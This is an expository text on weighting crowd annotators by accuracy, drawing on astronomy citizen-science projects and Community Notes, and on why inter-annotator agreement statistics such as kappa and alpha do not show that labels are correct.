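Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the odds of "yes" are 1 to 1 before anyone votes. Suppose also that each annotator is right with some probability a, whichever answer is true. A "yes" from an annotator multiplies the odds by a / (1 − a), and a "no" divides them by the same number. For someone who is 90% accurate, that number is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

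After all the votes are in, the requester should choose "yes" if the odds are above 1. It is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Each annotator then gets the weight

w = ln(a / (1 − a)).

The requester adds up the weights of the annotators who said "yes", subtracts the weights of those who said "no", and chooses "yes" if the total is positive. This always picks the more probable answer, so no other rule can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. The Dawid-Skene formula reduces to the same rule when each annotator is equally accurate on both classes.

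| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 65% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that an annotator's weight depends only on their own accuracy, not on who else is voting. This holds only if annotators make their mistakes independently, so two who copy from the same language model should share one weight.

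If an annotator's accuracy is below 50%, their weight is negative and their vote for "yes" counts as evidence for "no", so an annotator who is always wrong would be as useful as one who is always right. In practice, a requester should first check whether such an annotator has mixed up the two buttons.

If one annotator is 90% accurate and four others are 65% accurate, the first has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.62 each. The four have a combined weight of 2.48, so they can overrule the first only if they all agree, because three of them have a combined weight of just 1.86.

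All four are wrong together 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴) and right together 17.9% of the time (0.65⁴). The weighted vote is therefore right 90.4% of the time (0.9 × (1 − 0.015) + 0.1 × 0.179).

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 84.2% |
| Follow the best annotator | 90.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 90.4% |

Equal votes are clearly the worst choice here, because three weak annotators can outvote the strong one. But the weighted vote is only 0.4 points better than the strong annotator alone, and it costs five times as much. If a requester knows who the best annotator is, admitting only that person can be much better value than weighting everyone's votes.

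Using accuracy itself as the weight is a natural mistake. The strong annotator would get a weight of 0.90 and the others 0.65 each, so three weak annotators would still outvote the strong one and a fourth weak one, by 1.95 to 1.55. Accuracy would therefore be 84.2%, the same as with equal votes.

When one answer is rare, the requester also has to add the logarithm of its starting odds. If one image in 5,000 contains what the annotators are looking for, the total starts at −8.5. Reaching a 95% probability then takes six unanimous "yes" votes from annotators who are 90% accurate, or eleven from annotators who are 75% accurate.

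### Weights from short records

The proof assumes that the requester knows every annotator's accuracy. In practice, requesters have to estimate it, and the formula is very sensitive to estimates near 100%. An annotator who gets 10 out of 10 gold items right has a measured accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, so no number of other annotators could overrule them. Yet an annotator who is only 80% accurate has an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

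The usual remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which makes the estimate 11/12 and the weight 2.4, high but finite. Astronomers who use volunteers to search images from the Euclid space telescope apply this rule separately to each true class, according to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026).

Even with smoothing, a weak annotator can get too much weight by luck. In the example with five annotators, suppose the requester tests each of the four weak ones on ten gold items. There is a 30% chance that at least one of them gets nine or ten right and so receives a weight of at least 1.6, when the correct weight is 0.62.

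A requester can be more cautious by starting from the crowd's average accuracy. If past annotators were 70% accurate, the requester could give each new one an imaginary record of 7 right out of 10. An annotator who then gets ten out of ten real items right has an estimated accuracy of 17/20, or 85%, and a weight of 1.7.

*Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from another part of the Euclid project, tested whether individual weights are worth using when annotators have short track records. In the study, 769 volunteers graded 9,045 images as showing a definite, probable or possible gravitational lens, or none. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. The reference was the consensus of professional researchers.

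The median volunteer had only 13 answers to compare with the researchers' grades, but 16 entries to fill in their confusion matrix. As an alternative, Holloway and colleagues treated the whole crowd as a single person with one confusion matrix, based on 2,000 answers. For images without a lens, this gave the correct grade a probability of 85% after only four answers. For the in-between grades, both methods were equally slow. Individual weights had a clear advantage only for definite lenses.

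Even that advantage may be smaller in practice. Holloway and colleagues could estimate each volunteer's skill from all of that volunteer's other answers because researchers had already graded every real image in the test. In a live search, most images would have no known grade, so requesters would have far fewer graded answers from which to estimate skill.

### A few tiers instead of exact weights

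In the example with five annotators, the decisions are the same whenever the strong annotator's vote counts between two and four times as much as each of the others. So a requester with two tiers, who counts a top-tier vote as three and a lower-tier vote as one, would also get 90.4%.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) has an example with two strong voters, who are right 90% of the time, and weak voters, who are right 60% of the time. Each strong vote counts three times as much as a weak one. With three weak voters, the group is right 92.7% of the time under this tiered weighting, compared with 87.7% when all votes count equally. The log-odds formula would give the strong voters more than five times the weight of the weak ones, but the decisions would be the same.

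With small groups, the requester mostly needs to know which tier each annotator belongs in. Tiers also limit the damage when an annotator scores well by luck, because no one's vote can count for more than the top tier's weight.

Trust tiers lose information when annotators in the same tier differ a lot in accuracy. If annotators who are 99% and 85% accurate are both in the top tier and disagree, their votes cancel out. Log-odds weights would favor the more accurate one, who is right in 95% of such disagreements. Exact weights therefore make most sense for annotators with records long enough for the requester to tell 99% from 85%.

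### Where weighting helped and where it didn't

Space Warps, the project behind the Euclid searches, began with a search of 430,000 images from a telescope in Hawaii. *Space Warps* (2015) reports that about 37,000 volunteers took part. At first, two in five of the images they saw were training images with known answers, but this share later fell to one in ten. Half of the training images contained a simulated lens and half contained no lens. Volunteers weren't told that an image was a training image until they had answered, when they also learned whether they were right.

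A confusion matrix was calculated from each volunteer's answers to the training images, and it determined how far their vote moved the probability that an image contained a lens. An image left the search if its probability fell below one in ten million and became a candidate if it passed 95%. Candidates were then examined again in a second, more difficult stage.

The weighted votes found around 90% of the simulated lenses in both stages, with few false alarms. For comparison, the team repeated the analysis with everyone's accuracy fixed at 75%, which amounts to counting all votes equally. This version never found 80% of the lenses in the first stage or 60% in the second.

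These gains are large, but they were measured on the same training images used to set the weights. The team had also left out simulated lenses that were hard to see, and expected to find a smaller share of real lenses.

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to describe the shapes of galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) used no gold items and instead scored each volunteer's consistency with everyone else. Suppose 70% of volunteers choose answer a for some galaxy, 20% choose b and 10% choose c. A volunteer who chose a has a consistency of 0.8, the average of 0.7 (the share who agreed), 0.8 (the share who also rejected b) and 0.9 (the share who also rejected c). A volunteer who chose c has a consistency of 0.4, the average of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1.

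The project averaged these scores over everything a volunteer had done. If k is the average, the volunteer's weight was

w = min(1, (k / 0.6)^8.5).

Volunteers with an average of 0.6 or more had the maximum weight of 1. Below that, the weight fell steeply, to 0.21 for an average of 0.5 and 0.03 for an average of 0.4. The project then recalculated the vote shares with these weights and repeated the procedure. About 95% of volunteers kept full weight, and about 1% ended up with a weight below 0.01.

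The *Galaxy Zoo* (2016) paper on Hubble images called the overall effect of weighting minimal, and the *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) paper on the project's first round had already reported that a similar scheme did not change the classifications. With a median of 44 votes per galaxy, two careless votes shift any answer's share by less than five percentage points. Images in Space Warps typically got around ten votes, and lenses are so rare that a few bad votes could easily cause one to be missed.

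The weights did catch one kind of behaviour, in which volunteers labelled hundreds of galaxies "star or artifact", probably because this answer led straight to the next picture while the others led to more questions. For a later survey, the team added follow-up questions to that answer for unrelated reasons, and the behaviour disappeared. Weighting would then have reduced the influence of only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers, so the team stopped using it, according to the *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) paper on the Cosmic Dawn survey.

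### Community Notes

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, uses reputation in all three ways. Its contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. New contributors must build up a good record of rating notes before they can write their own, which is a form of admission.

According to documentation that Community Notes published in 2024, a high ratio of helpful notes can also help get an author's next note shown to raters.

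Community Notes weights raters in just two tiers. Everyone's ratings count in the first round of scoring. Under the 2024 rules, a rater needs at least 10 ratings and a helpfulness score of at least 0.66 to count in the second round. The score depends on how well the rater's earlier ratings matched the final outcomes. According to *Community Notes by X*, people who are bad at predicting the group's decision drop out of the second round.

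The thresholds may have changed since, but in 2026 X still showed a note only if enough contributors with different points of view found it helpful. The scoring model is designed to separate a note's helpfulness from its appeal to one side, so that raters can't earn a good record just by agreeing with their own side.

### Sending items up the tiers

Routing makes sense when experts are scarce and much of the work doesn't need them. On images without a lens, Holloway and colleagues found that one researcher's answer was worth only 1.9 volunteers' answers. If researchers had skipped every image with more than a 90% probability of being a non-lens, based on the volunteers' grades, they would have made 45,000 fewer classifications and avoided 70% of the non-lenses, while losing only 1.5% of the definite and probable lenses.

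The next Euclid search was much bigger, so the astronomers had to filter more aggressively. Software first went through 68 million objects. Volunteers then answered a yes-or-no question about the best candidates, and a second group graded those that scored well. In the end, researchers saw about 25,000 objects.

To estimate the losses, the astronomers applied the same thresholds to known lenses. In one test area, 26% of the definite and probable lenses scored high enough in the yes-or-no stage to go straight to researchers. Another 72% went to the grading stage, but only a quarter of those passed. Overall, the volunteers' scores would have sent 44% of these lenses to researchers.

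The difference is in what the lower tier has to decide. Volunteers were good at rejecting obvious non-lenses, but the larger search needed them to pick the best of the doubtful cases, on which even researchers disagreed. The astronomers chose this threshold because researchers had no time to look at more cases.

The top tier needs checking as well. Some researchers gave high grades much more readily than others, so *ECLIPSE B* describes a correction for each researcher, based on how their grades compared with their colleagues' average. This makes the grades more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that most researchers share.

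### When the majority sets the record

Weighting annotators by their agreement with the majority penalizes anyone who is right when most others are wrong. In the earlier example, a fifth of chatbot replies explain a forbidden method after an opening refusal. Suppose nine annotators stop reading at the refusal but label everything else correctly, while a tenth reads to the end and labels every reply correctly. Measured against the majority, the nine are 100% accurate and the tenth is 80% accurate. Measured against gold items drawn at random from the same replies, the nine would score about 80% and the tenth 100%.

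Repeating the calculation makes this worse because the new weights reduce the tenth annotator's influence on the consensus, which determines the next set of weights.

The *Galaxy Zoo* (2016) paper on the CANDELS survey argues that averaging over a volunteer's whole history preserves differences of opinion among people who usually agree. The arithmetic supports this. If every galaxy had the 70-20-10 split described above, a volunteer could choose the least popular answer half the time and still average 0.6, which is enough for full weight.

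This protection comes from the generous threshold. With log-odds weights, the tenth annotator would have a weight of 1.4, while the weights of the other nine would be limited only by the smoothing. Gold items that most people get wrong are the best protection, but a requester has to know about the problem to write them.

### Influence in a few hands

In the first stage of Space Warps, 1% of the volunteers (375 people) made 90% of the total contribution, a measure that combined each person's skill with the number of images they had looked at. This concentration came mostly from effort rather than weighting. Skill was spread much more widely, and many other volunteers were good enough to have contributed as much if they had looked at more images. An equal vote would also have given a lot of influence to the people who did most of the work.

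Weighting made individual mistakes more dangerous. In one case, after about 20 volunteers had classified an image without a lens, its estimated probability of containing one was low. Then a single wrong answer from a very highly rated volunteer pushed it over the threshold for a candidate. Someone with an estimated accuracy of 99% can outvote seven people who all agree and are each 65% accurate.

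Capping the weights would prevent this. With a cap of 2.2, four such people are enough to overrule anybody. But too low a cap brings back the problems of an equal vote, which the Space Warps team found were more common. They attributed around 60% of the missed lenses to noise from low-skill, inexperienced volunteers. They suggested bringing in more skilled people for difficult images, which would mean assigning those images according to volunteers' records.

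### Old records and new annotators

Accuracy averaged over a long record can hide a recent decline. Suppose an annotator got 95 of the first 100 gold items right, then became careless and got 60 of the next 100. The overall score is still 77.5%. If one item in ten is gold, the requester has by then accepted 900 ordinary labels at the lower accuracy. Using only the latest 50 gold items would show the drop sooner, but the estimate would be noisier.

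Skill may also change in less regular ways. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated annotators whose accuracy depended on mood and tiredness. Choosing annotators by these factors as well as past accuracy led to fewer errors than choosing by past accuracy alone. This is unsurprising, since the effect was built into the simulation. A real requester would also have to find out how tired the annotators were.

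An annotator's record on one task may also not predict their accuracy on another. Someone who is excellent at spotting spam may be poor at judging medical advice, so a requester who carries over a score should treat it as a starting guess and replace it with one based on gold items from the new task.

New annotators have no record. The Euclid rule starts them at 50% accuracy, so their first answers do not affect the result. The Hubble project instead gave full weight to volunteers who had not logged in, partly because a sister project had found that anonymous and registered volunteers were about equally consistent.

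The Space Warps team tried two ways to avoid wasting newcomers' early work. The first was to start everyone at 75% and update from there, which detected only slightly fewer lenses. The second was to wait until the end and use each person's whole history to weight all their answers, including the first ones. In the harder second stage, this found more than 85% of the simulated lenses with no false alarms, although the team called the evidence for an improvement marginal.

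### Annotators who lose work

When Galaxy Zoo gives a volunteer's labels less weight, the volunteer loses nothing else, but for people who label for a living, a lower tier can mean less work or none. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among data workers' problems. It is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Neither organization is a neutral observer, but few other researchers have asked these workers about their experience.

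Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a time limit per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. A low score under such conditions reflects on the employer as much as on the annotator. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google, said data workers are treated as "little more than employee ID numbers".

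Some good annotators would also lose their place by chance alone. Suppose the top tier requires 45 correct answers on the latest 50 gold items. An annotator whose true accuracy is 90% will fall short 38% of the time. If people enter the tier at 45 but leave it only when they fall below 40, the same annotator has a 1% chance of losing their place at any one check. However, someone whose accuracy has slipped to 80% will often stay in the tier.

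Lowering an annotator's weight is gentler than taking away their work, provided that pay doesn't depend on the weight. It also gives the requester a chance to discover a mistaken rating, because the annotator keeps answering gold items and can improve their score, which they couldn't do after losing access.

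## Inter-annotator agreement and why it does not measure correctness

Gold items, expert review and annotator records take extra work to set up. Agreement is easier to measure, because the requester only has to give some items to more than one person and compare the labels. Researchers report it more often than any other check, and many treat it as evidence that the labels are correct. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) point out that a 1997 manual for labelling recorded conversations describes kappa, a measure of agreement, as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

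### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. A and B, who marked chatbot replies as harmful or not, agreed on 92.57% of them. But annotators can also agree by chance. Two who choose between two labels by coin toss agree half the time, and two who each answer "yes" to a random 95% of items agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

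Most other measures correct for luck with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Observed agreement is the percentage agreement. Expected agreement is what the annotators would reach if they assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative number means less than that.

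A marked 15.33% of the replies harmful and B marked 9.81%. By chance, they would both mark a reply harmful 1.50% of the time and both mark it not harmful 76.36% of the time, so the expected agreement is 77.87%. Their coefficient is therefore (0.9257 − 0.7787) / (1 − 0.7787), or 0.66. This version, which uses each person's own label rates, is Cohen's kappa.

| Measure | Who labels | Kind of label |
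|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two people, or the average over all pairs | Any categories |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people label every item | Categories without an order |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of people per item, not necessarily the same people | Categories without an order |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of people, with gaps allowed | Categories, ordered scales or numbers |

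Fleiss' kappa compares every pair of annotators on each item. If two out of three say "yes" and the other says "no", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement score is one third. The agreement expected by chance is calculated from all annotators' pooled labels.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). For plain categories, this is the same formula rearranged. On a five-point scale, the requester can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. When two people label every item, alpha approximately equals Cohen's kappa only if one person uses each label as often as the other does, because alpha pools their labels, as Fleiss' kappa does. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates the two measures without that condition.

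Some researchers report a correlation between annotators' ratings instead. But if one annotator always rates items one point higher than the other does, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

### When nearly all items belong to one class

Two annotators label 100 yes-or-no items and agree on 90 of them. Their ten disagreements split evenly, so each says "yes" five times when the other says "no". Kappa then depends on how the 90 agreements divide between "yes" and "no":

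| Both say yes | Both say no | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, each annotator says "yes" to 95 items, so we would expect them to agree on 90.5 items by chance, slightly more than the 90 they actually agree on.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) compared translated test questions for AI models with questions written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each language, three professional annotators judged whether each of 100 locally written questions required knowledge of a particular culture or region. Almost all of the Danish questions required such knowledge because they came from official citizenship and residence exams.

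| | All three agree | Majority says "culture-specific" | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 84% | 97 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Estonian | 91% | 22 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Gwet's AC1 differs from Fleiss' kappa in how it calculates the agreement expected by chance. If p is the overall share of "yes" labels, kappa uses p² + (1 − p)², while AC1 uses 2p(1 − p). When nearly all labels are the same, expected agreement is close to 1 for kappa and close to 0 for AC1. The three imaginary tables above have AC1 values of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.89.

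Thellmann and colleagues attribute the low Danish kappa to the rarity of one class. Researchers disagree about whether a low kappa caused by a rare class reflects a flaw in the measure or correctly indicates unreliable annotation.

To see why people call it a defect, imagine two annotators who are right 95% of the time on both classes and make independent mistakes. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the base rate is, but kappa changes a lot:

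| Share of items that are truly "yes" | Kappa | Chance that one annotator's "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 16% |

The annotators are equally good in every row, so kappa can't measure their skill. When a collection contains few harmful replies, even excellent annotators can have a very low kappa.

The last column supports the other side. When only 1% of items are truly "yes", five out of six "yes" labels are wrong, and anyone who plans to use those labels needs to be warned. The Danish figures show a similar problem. They fit only one set of counts, in which all three annotators chose "culture-specific" for 82 questions and "general" for 2, while 15 of the other 16 had a single vote for "general". The annotators thus agreed very little about which questions were general.

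AC1 can hide this problem. The two annotators who say "yes" to a random 95% of items have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.90. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 had the advantage of varying less than kappa between small samples. It also cites Vach and Gerke (2023), who argue that AC1 can't fix kappa because the two measure different things.

I think a low kappa is a fair reason to doubt the labels for the rare class but weak evidence against the annotators. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards.

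The choice of agreement coefficient can change whether a dataset's labels are judged reliable. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and answers to questions. For problems with factual accuracy, kappa was 0.18 and AC1 was 0.75, and the researchers considered the labels dependable because of the AC1. For the overall judgement of whether a text was slop, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. The researchers attribute these low values to how few texts the editors called slop, but the editors called 36% of texts slop on average. At that rate, the agreement expected by chance is at most about 54%, close to the 50% for evenly balanced labels, so the low kappas reflect real disagreement about what slop was.

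### Where the thresholds come from

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, persuaded language researchers to adopt kappa. Most of the thresholds they use to decide whether kappa is high enough come from two older works in other fields.

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, named ranges of kappa. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and meant them for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four grades from certain multiple sclerosis to none. The neurologists gave the same grade to only 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of 0.21, at the bottom of the "fair" range.

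The same annotators can get almost any rating on the scale, depending on the base rate. The pair who are 95% accurate go from "almost perfect" agreement at a base rate of 50% to "slight" at 1%. A and B have "substantial" agreement, but if A's labels are the true ones, B missed two in five harmful replies. Klie and colleagues make a weaker objection, that the scale assumes only two classes, but the neurologists used four.

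The other thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote about content analysis, the systematic study of texts and other media. He considered labels reliable if alpha was at least 0.8, and good enough for tentative conclusions if it was between 0.667 and 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was lower than that. He later said that 0.8 was the absolute minimum and 0.9 would be better. The threshold is a rule of thumb for studying correlations between variables, but most AI researchers use labels to train and test models.

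No theory connects any of these thresholds to a particular rate of wrong labels. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* more sensibly advises that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the labels.

Few papers apply the thresholds. Of those in Klie and colleagues' survey that reported agreement, 52% gave the number without interpreting it, and 16% cited a published scale. Some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. Most of the alpha values were below 0.667.

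### From agreement to correct labels

The usual argument for treating agreement as evidence of correct labels has several steps:

1. The annotators worked independently.
2. They agreed more often than luck would explain, so something about the items led them to the same labels.
3. That something was the property the requester asked about.
4. The items they both labelled are typical of the whole dataset.
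5. So most of the labels in the dataset are correct.

Kappa and alpha only correct for chance agreement, and can't show that the annotators worked independently. If two annotators paste every item into the same language model and submit the same answers, their kappa is 1, as long as those answers include both labels.

The third step is the weakest. When annotators stop reading a chatbot reply at the refusal, the reply does lead them to the same label, but they are judging its opening sentence rather than the harmful content after it, so they agree on the wrong label.

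When annotators' mistakes are independent, agreement really does measure accuracy. If two annotators each have accuracy a on yes-or-no items, the earlier formula for their rate of agreement becomes

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Annotators who are 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, and those who are 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. The requester can also work backwards:

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

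As before, this assumes that the annotators are better than chance.

A shared misreading makes the estimate much too high. In the earlier example, everyone misread the same 20% of items and was 87.5% accurate on the rest, so each annotator was 70% accurate overall. Two of them agree on all the misread items and on 78% of the others, or 82.5% in total. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 90%, which is 20 points too high, and the annotators' labels alone would not reveal the error.

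The fourth step can fail too, even with independent annotators. Many projects measure agreement on a small batch and then have one person label everything else. If the batch came from a training session with clear examples, or the annotators knew somebody would compare their answers, they probably agreed more than they would have on ordinary work.

### Random mistakes and habits

Reidsma and Carletta tested how different kinds of labelling mistakes affect an AI model. They generated 3,000 artificial items, each with one visible feature and one of five true labels, and added mistakes to the labels. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items with the flawed labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000, against both the flawed labels and the true ones. They repeated this at 200 levels of agreement, from a kappa of 0 to 1.

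Random mistakes did little harm. They contained no pattern for the network to learn, so it mostly learned the real connection between feature and label. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because wrong test labels caused some of its correct answers to be counted as errors.

When the simulated annotators instead overused the rarest label, the network learned this bias along with the real pattern. The test labels had the same bias, so the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy whenever kappa was low enough.

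The level of kappa at which the scores became misleading depended on how closely the feature and the true label were related. When the relationship was very strong, the scores were misleading only below a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, they became misleading at values between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers tolerate. When it was weak, they could be misleading even above 0.8.

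Real annotators have habits like this. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of the word "yeah" in a conversation, which can mean that the speaker agrees or is just listening. An annotator may strongly favour one of these labels.

The experiment used artificial data with a single feature, so the exact turning points won't apply to real projects. The general problem should still occur, because any model that learns from labels can also learn the labellers' habits.

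Kappa is bad at detecting one annotator's tendency to favour a label. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, discuss how kappa changes when annotators use labels at different rates. Suppose two annotators label 100 items, with 85 joint "yes" answers, 5 joint "no" answers and 10 disagreements. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.44. If they all go in the same direction, the result is more worrying, since one annotator has a clear tendency to say "yes" more often than the other. But expected agreement falls slightly, so kappa rises to 0.46.

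Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether one's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern. This doesn't work on yes-or-no items, because the two labels in a disagreement are always opposites, but the requester can instead count how often the disagreement goes each way. A saw harm where B didn't 68 times, and B saw harm where A didn't 10 times. Similarly, the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" for 33 patients whom the New Orleans neurologist graded "probable", and the reverse happened only 5 times.

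### Good labels despite low agreement

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) concludes that high agreement on standard measures is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Annotators can agree because they make the same mistakes, and many weak annotators who often disagree can still produce a good consensus.

If 25 annotators are each 70% accurate on balanced yes-or-no items and make independent mistakes, any two of them agree on only 58% of the items. Their kappa is 0.16, which is usually described as "slight" agreement, but the majority of the 25 is right 98% of the time. Another 25 annotators like them would reach the same majority label on 97% of the items. If the dataset uses the majority vote, agreement between two such groups matters more than agreement between two individuals.

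Passonneau and Carpenter studied a task in which annotators read a sentence and chose which dictionary meaning a particular word had in it. Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues had already found, in *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, that agreement on this task varied widely from word to word. Their annotators, about six in number, had equal training and experience, so the differences came from the words, though the number of available meanings didn't explain them.

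Passonneau and Carpenter asked crowdworkers to label up to 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words. The published data, the *MASC Word Sense Sentence Corpus, Crowdsourced subset*, has up to 25 labels per sentence. They analysed these with the Dawid-Skene model, which assigned a high probability to most of the labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Crowdsourcing the labels also cost less than half as much as the conventional method.

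A requester can't tell from a single coefficient whether low agreement comes from one careless annotator, two meanings that everybody confuses, or a few very hard sentences. The model gives separate estimates for annotators and items, so the requester can remove the annotator, merge the meanings or send the hard sentences to an expert. But its probabilities depend on the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently.

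### Raising agreement without improving the labels

Harvey and colleagues found that most of the researchers they interviewed tried to reach high agreement, although several knew that it didn't guarantee correct labels. They felt others wouldn't accept their data without it. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Researchers under this pressure can easily raise agreement in ways that do little to improve the labels.

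The most obvious way to raise agreement is to drop the disputed items. If A and B's employer dropped the 78 replies on which they disagreed, percentage agreement and kappa would both be perfect. But the dataset would lose 46% of the 171 replies that at least one of them called harmful, including most of its borderline cases of harm, and none of the 879 that both called harmless.

Dropping disputed items raises agreement to 100%, but how much it improves accuracy depends on whether the annotators' mistakes are independent. If they are, and two annotators are each 80% accurate, the labels they agree on are 94% accurate. In the example with the shared misreading, accuracy rises only from 70% to 74%, because the annotators agree on all the misread items.

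In Klie and colleagues' survey, 9% of the papers that used human annotators filtered their data by agreement. Thellmann and colleagues also removed low-consensus items from their translated questions. Klie and colleagues recommend finding out why annotators disagree before removing anything, and improving the guidelines if possible.

A subtler way to raise agreement is to collect more labels than necessary and keep the ones that agree best. If five people label each yes-or-no item and the requester keeps the three most similar labels, those three will always be identical, because at least three of any five yes-or-no answers must match. Kappa would then be 1 even if all five people chose their labels by tossing coins. Anyone who reports agreement after this kind of selection should also report it for all the labels collected.

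Merging categories has a similar effect. Landis and Koch combined "certain" with "probable" multiple sclerosis, and "possible" with "doubtful", to see where the neurologists disagreed. For the Winnipeg patients, this raises percentage agreement from 43% to 74% and kappa from 0.21 to 0.41, or from "fair" to "moderate", although the neurologists' judgements have not changed. The merged categories are good enough for a doctor who only needs to know whether the disease is likely, but not for someone who needs to tell "certain" from "probable".

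Labelling larger units of text can also hide disagreement. If one annotator marks the first sentence of a three-sentence exchange as a gender stereotype and another marks the third, they disagree on two sentences out of three. If they label the whole exchange instead, they agree completely. The team that labelled trial transcripts raised its agreement this way, but could no longer count repeated insinuations.

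When annotators can choose several labels per item, a long list of labels also raises percentage agreement. Menzner and Leidner describe three annotators who looked for 31 kinds of bias in news sentences. On one sentence, the first annotator chose two kinds that neither of the others chose. Pairs of annotators still agreed on an average of 89% of the 31 yes-or-no decisions, because all three left most kinds unmarked. Adding more kinds of bias that don't occur in the sentence would have raised the figure further.

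### What low agreement can show

Low agreement is much better evidence than high agreement. If each item has one correct label, at least one person is wrong whenever two annotators disagree. Their average accuracy therefore can't be higher than

(1 + agreement) / 2.

Two annotators who agree on 60% of items are at most 80% accurate on average. This holds for any number of classes, whether or not their mistakes are independent. For A and B, the limit is 96.3%. Agreement sets no useful lower limit, because A and B could both be wrong on all 972 replies where they agree, which would make their average accuracy 3.7%.

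A requester who finds low agreement in a small pilot study knows that something is wrong with the annotators, the instructions or the items, or that some items don't have a single correct label. Finding this out after labelling 100 items is much cheaper than after labelling 10,000.

Agreement is more useful when calculated separately for each class. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of items that both annotators labelled "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" labels they gave. A and B agreed on 96% of their "not harmful" labels but only 70% of their "harmful" ones. In the imaginary table with 90 joint "yes" answers, agreement is 95% on "yes" and zero on "no". These figures show which labels are doubtful without requiring a choice between kappa and AC1.

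A confidence interval shows how much a coefficient depends on the particular items in the sample. A rough 95% interval for kappa is

kappa ± 1.96 × √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − expected),

where n is the number of items. For the 100 items with 45 agreements on each answer, this gives 0.80 ± 0.12. For those with 85 and 5, it gives 0.44 ± 0.33, a range from "slight" to "substantial". The interval is so wide because there are few "no" labels, and a handful of different answers would change kappa a lot. Thellmann and colleagues report an interval from −0.05 to 0.51 for the Danish questions, so even the low value of 0.25 is very uncertain. When one class is rare, a requester needs many more doubly labelled items, or a sample that deliberately includes more of the rare class.

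Requesters can also have the same person label the same items again after some time, though very few papers report doing so. Such a retest would help explain why A and B disagreed on 7.4% of the replies. If they followed the same rule and only made random slips, each should disagree with their own earlier labels about as often as they disagree with each other. If each changed about 7% of their labels, carelessness could explain nearly all of the disagreement. If each changed only 2%, most of it must come from differences in how they understand harm, and the requester should clarify the definition.

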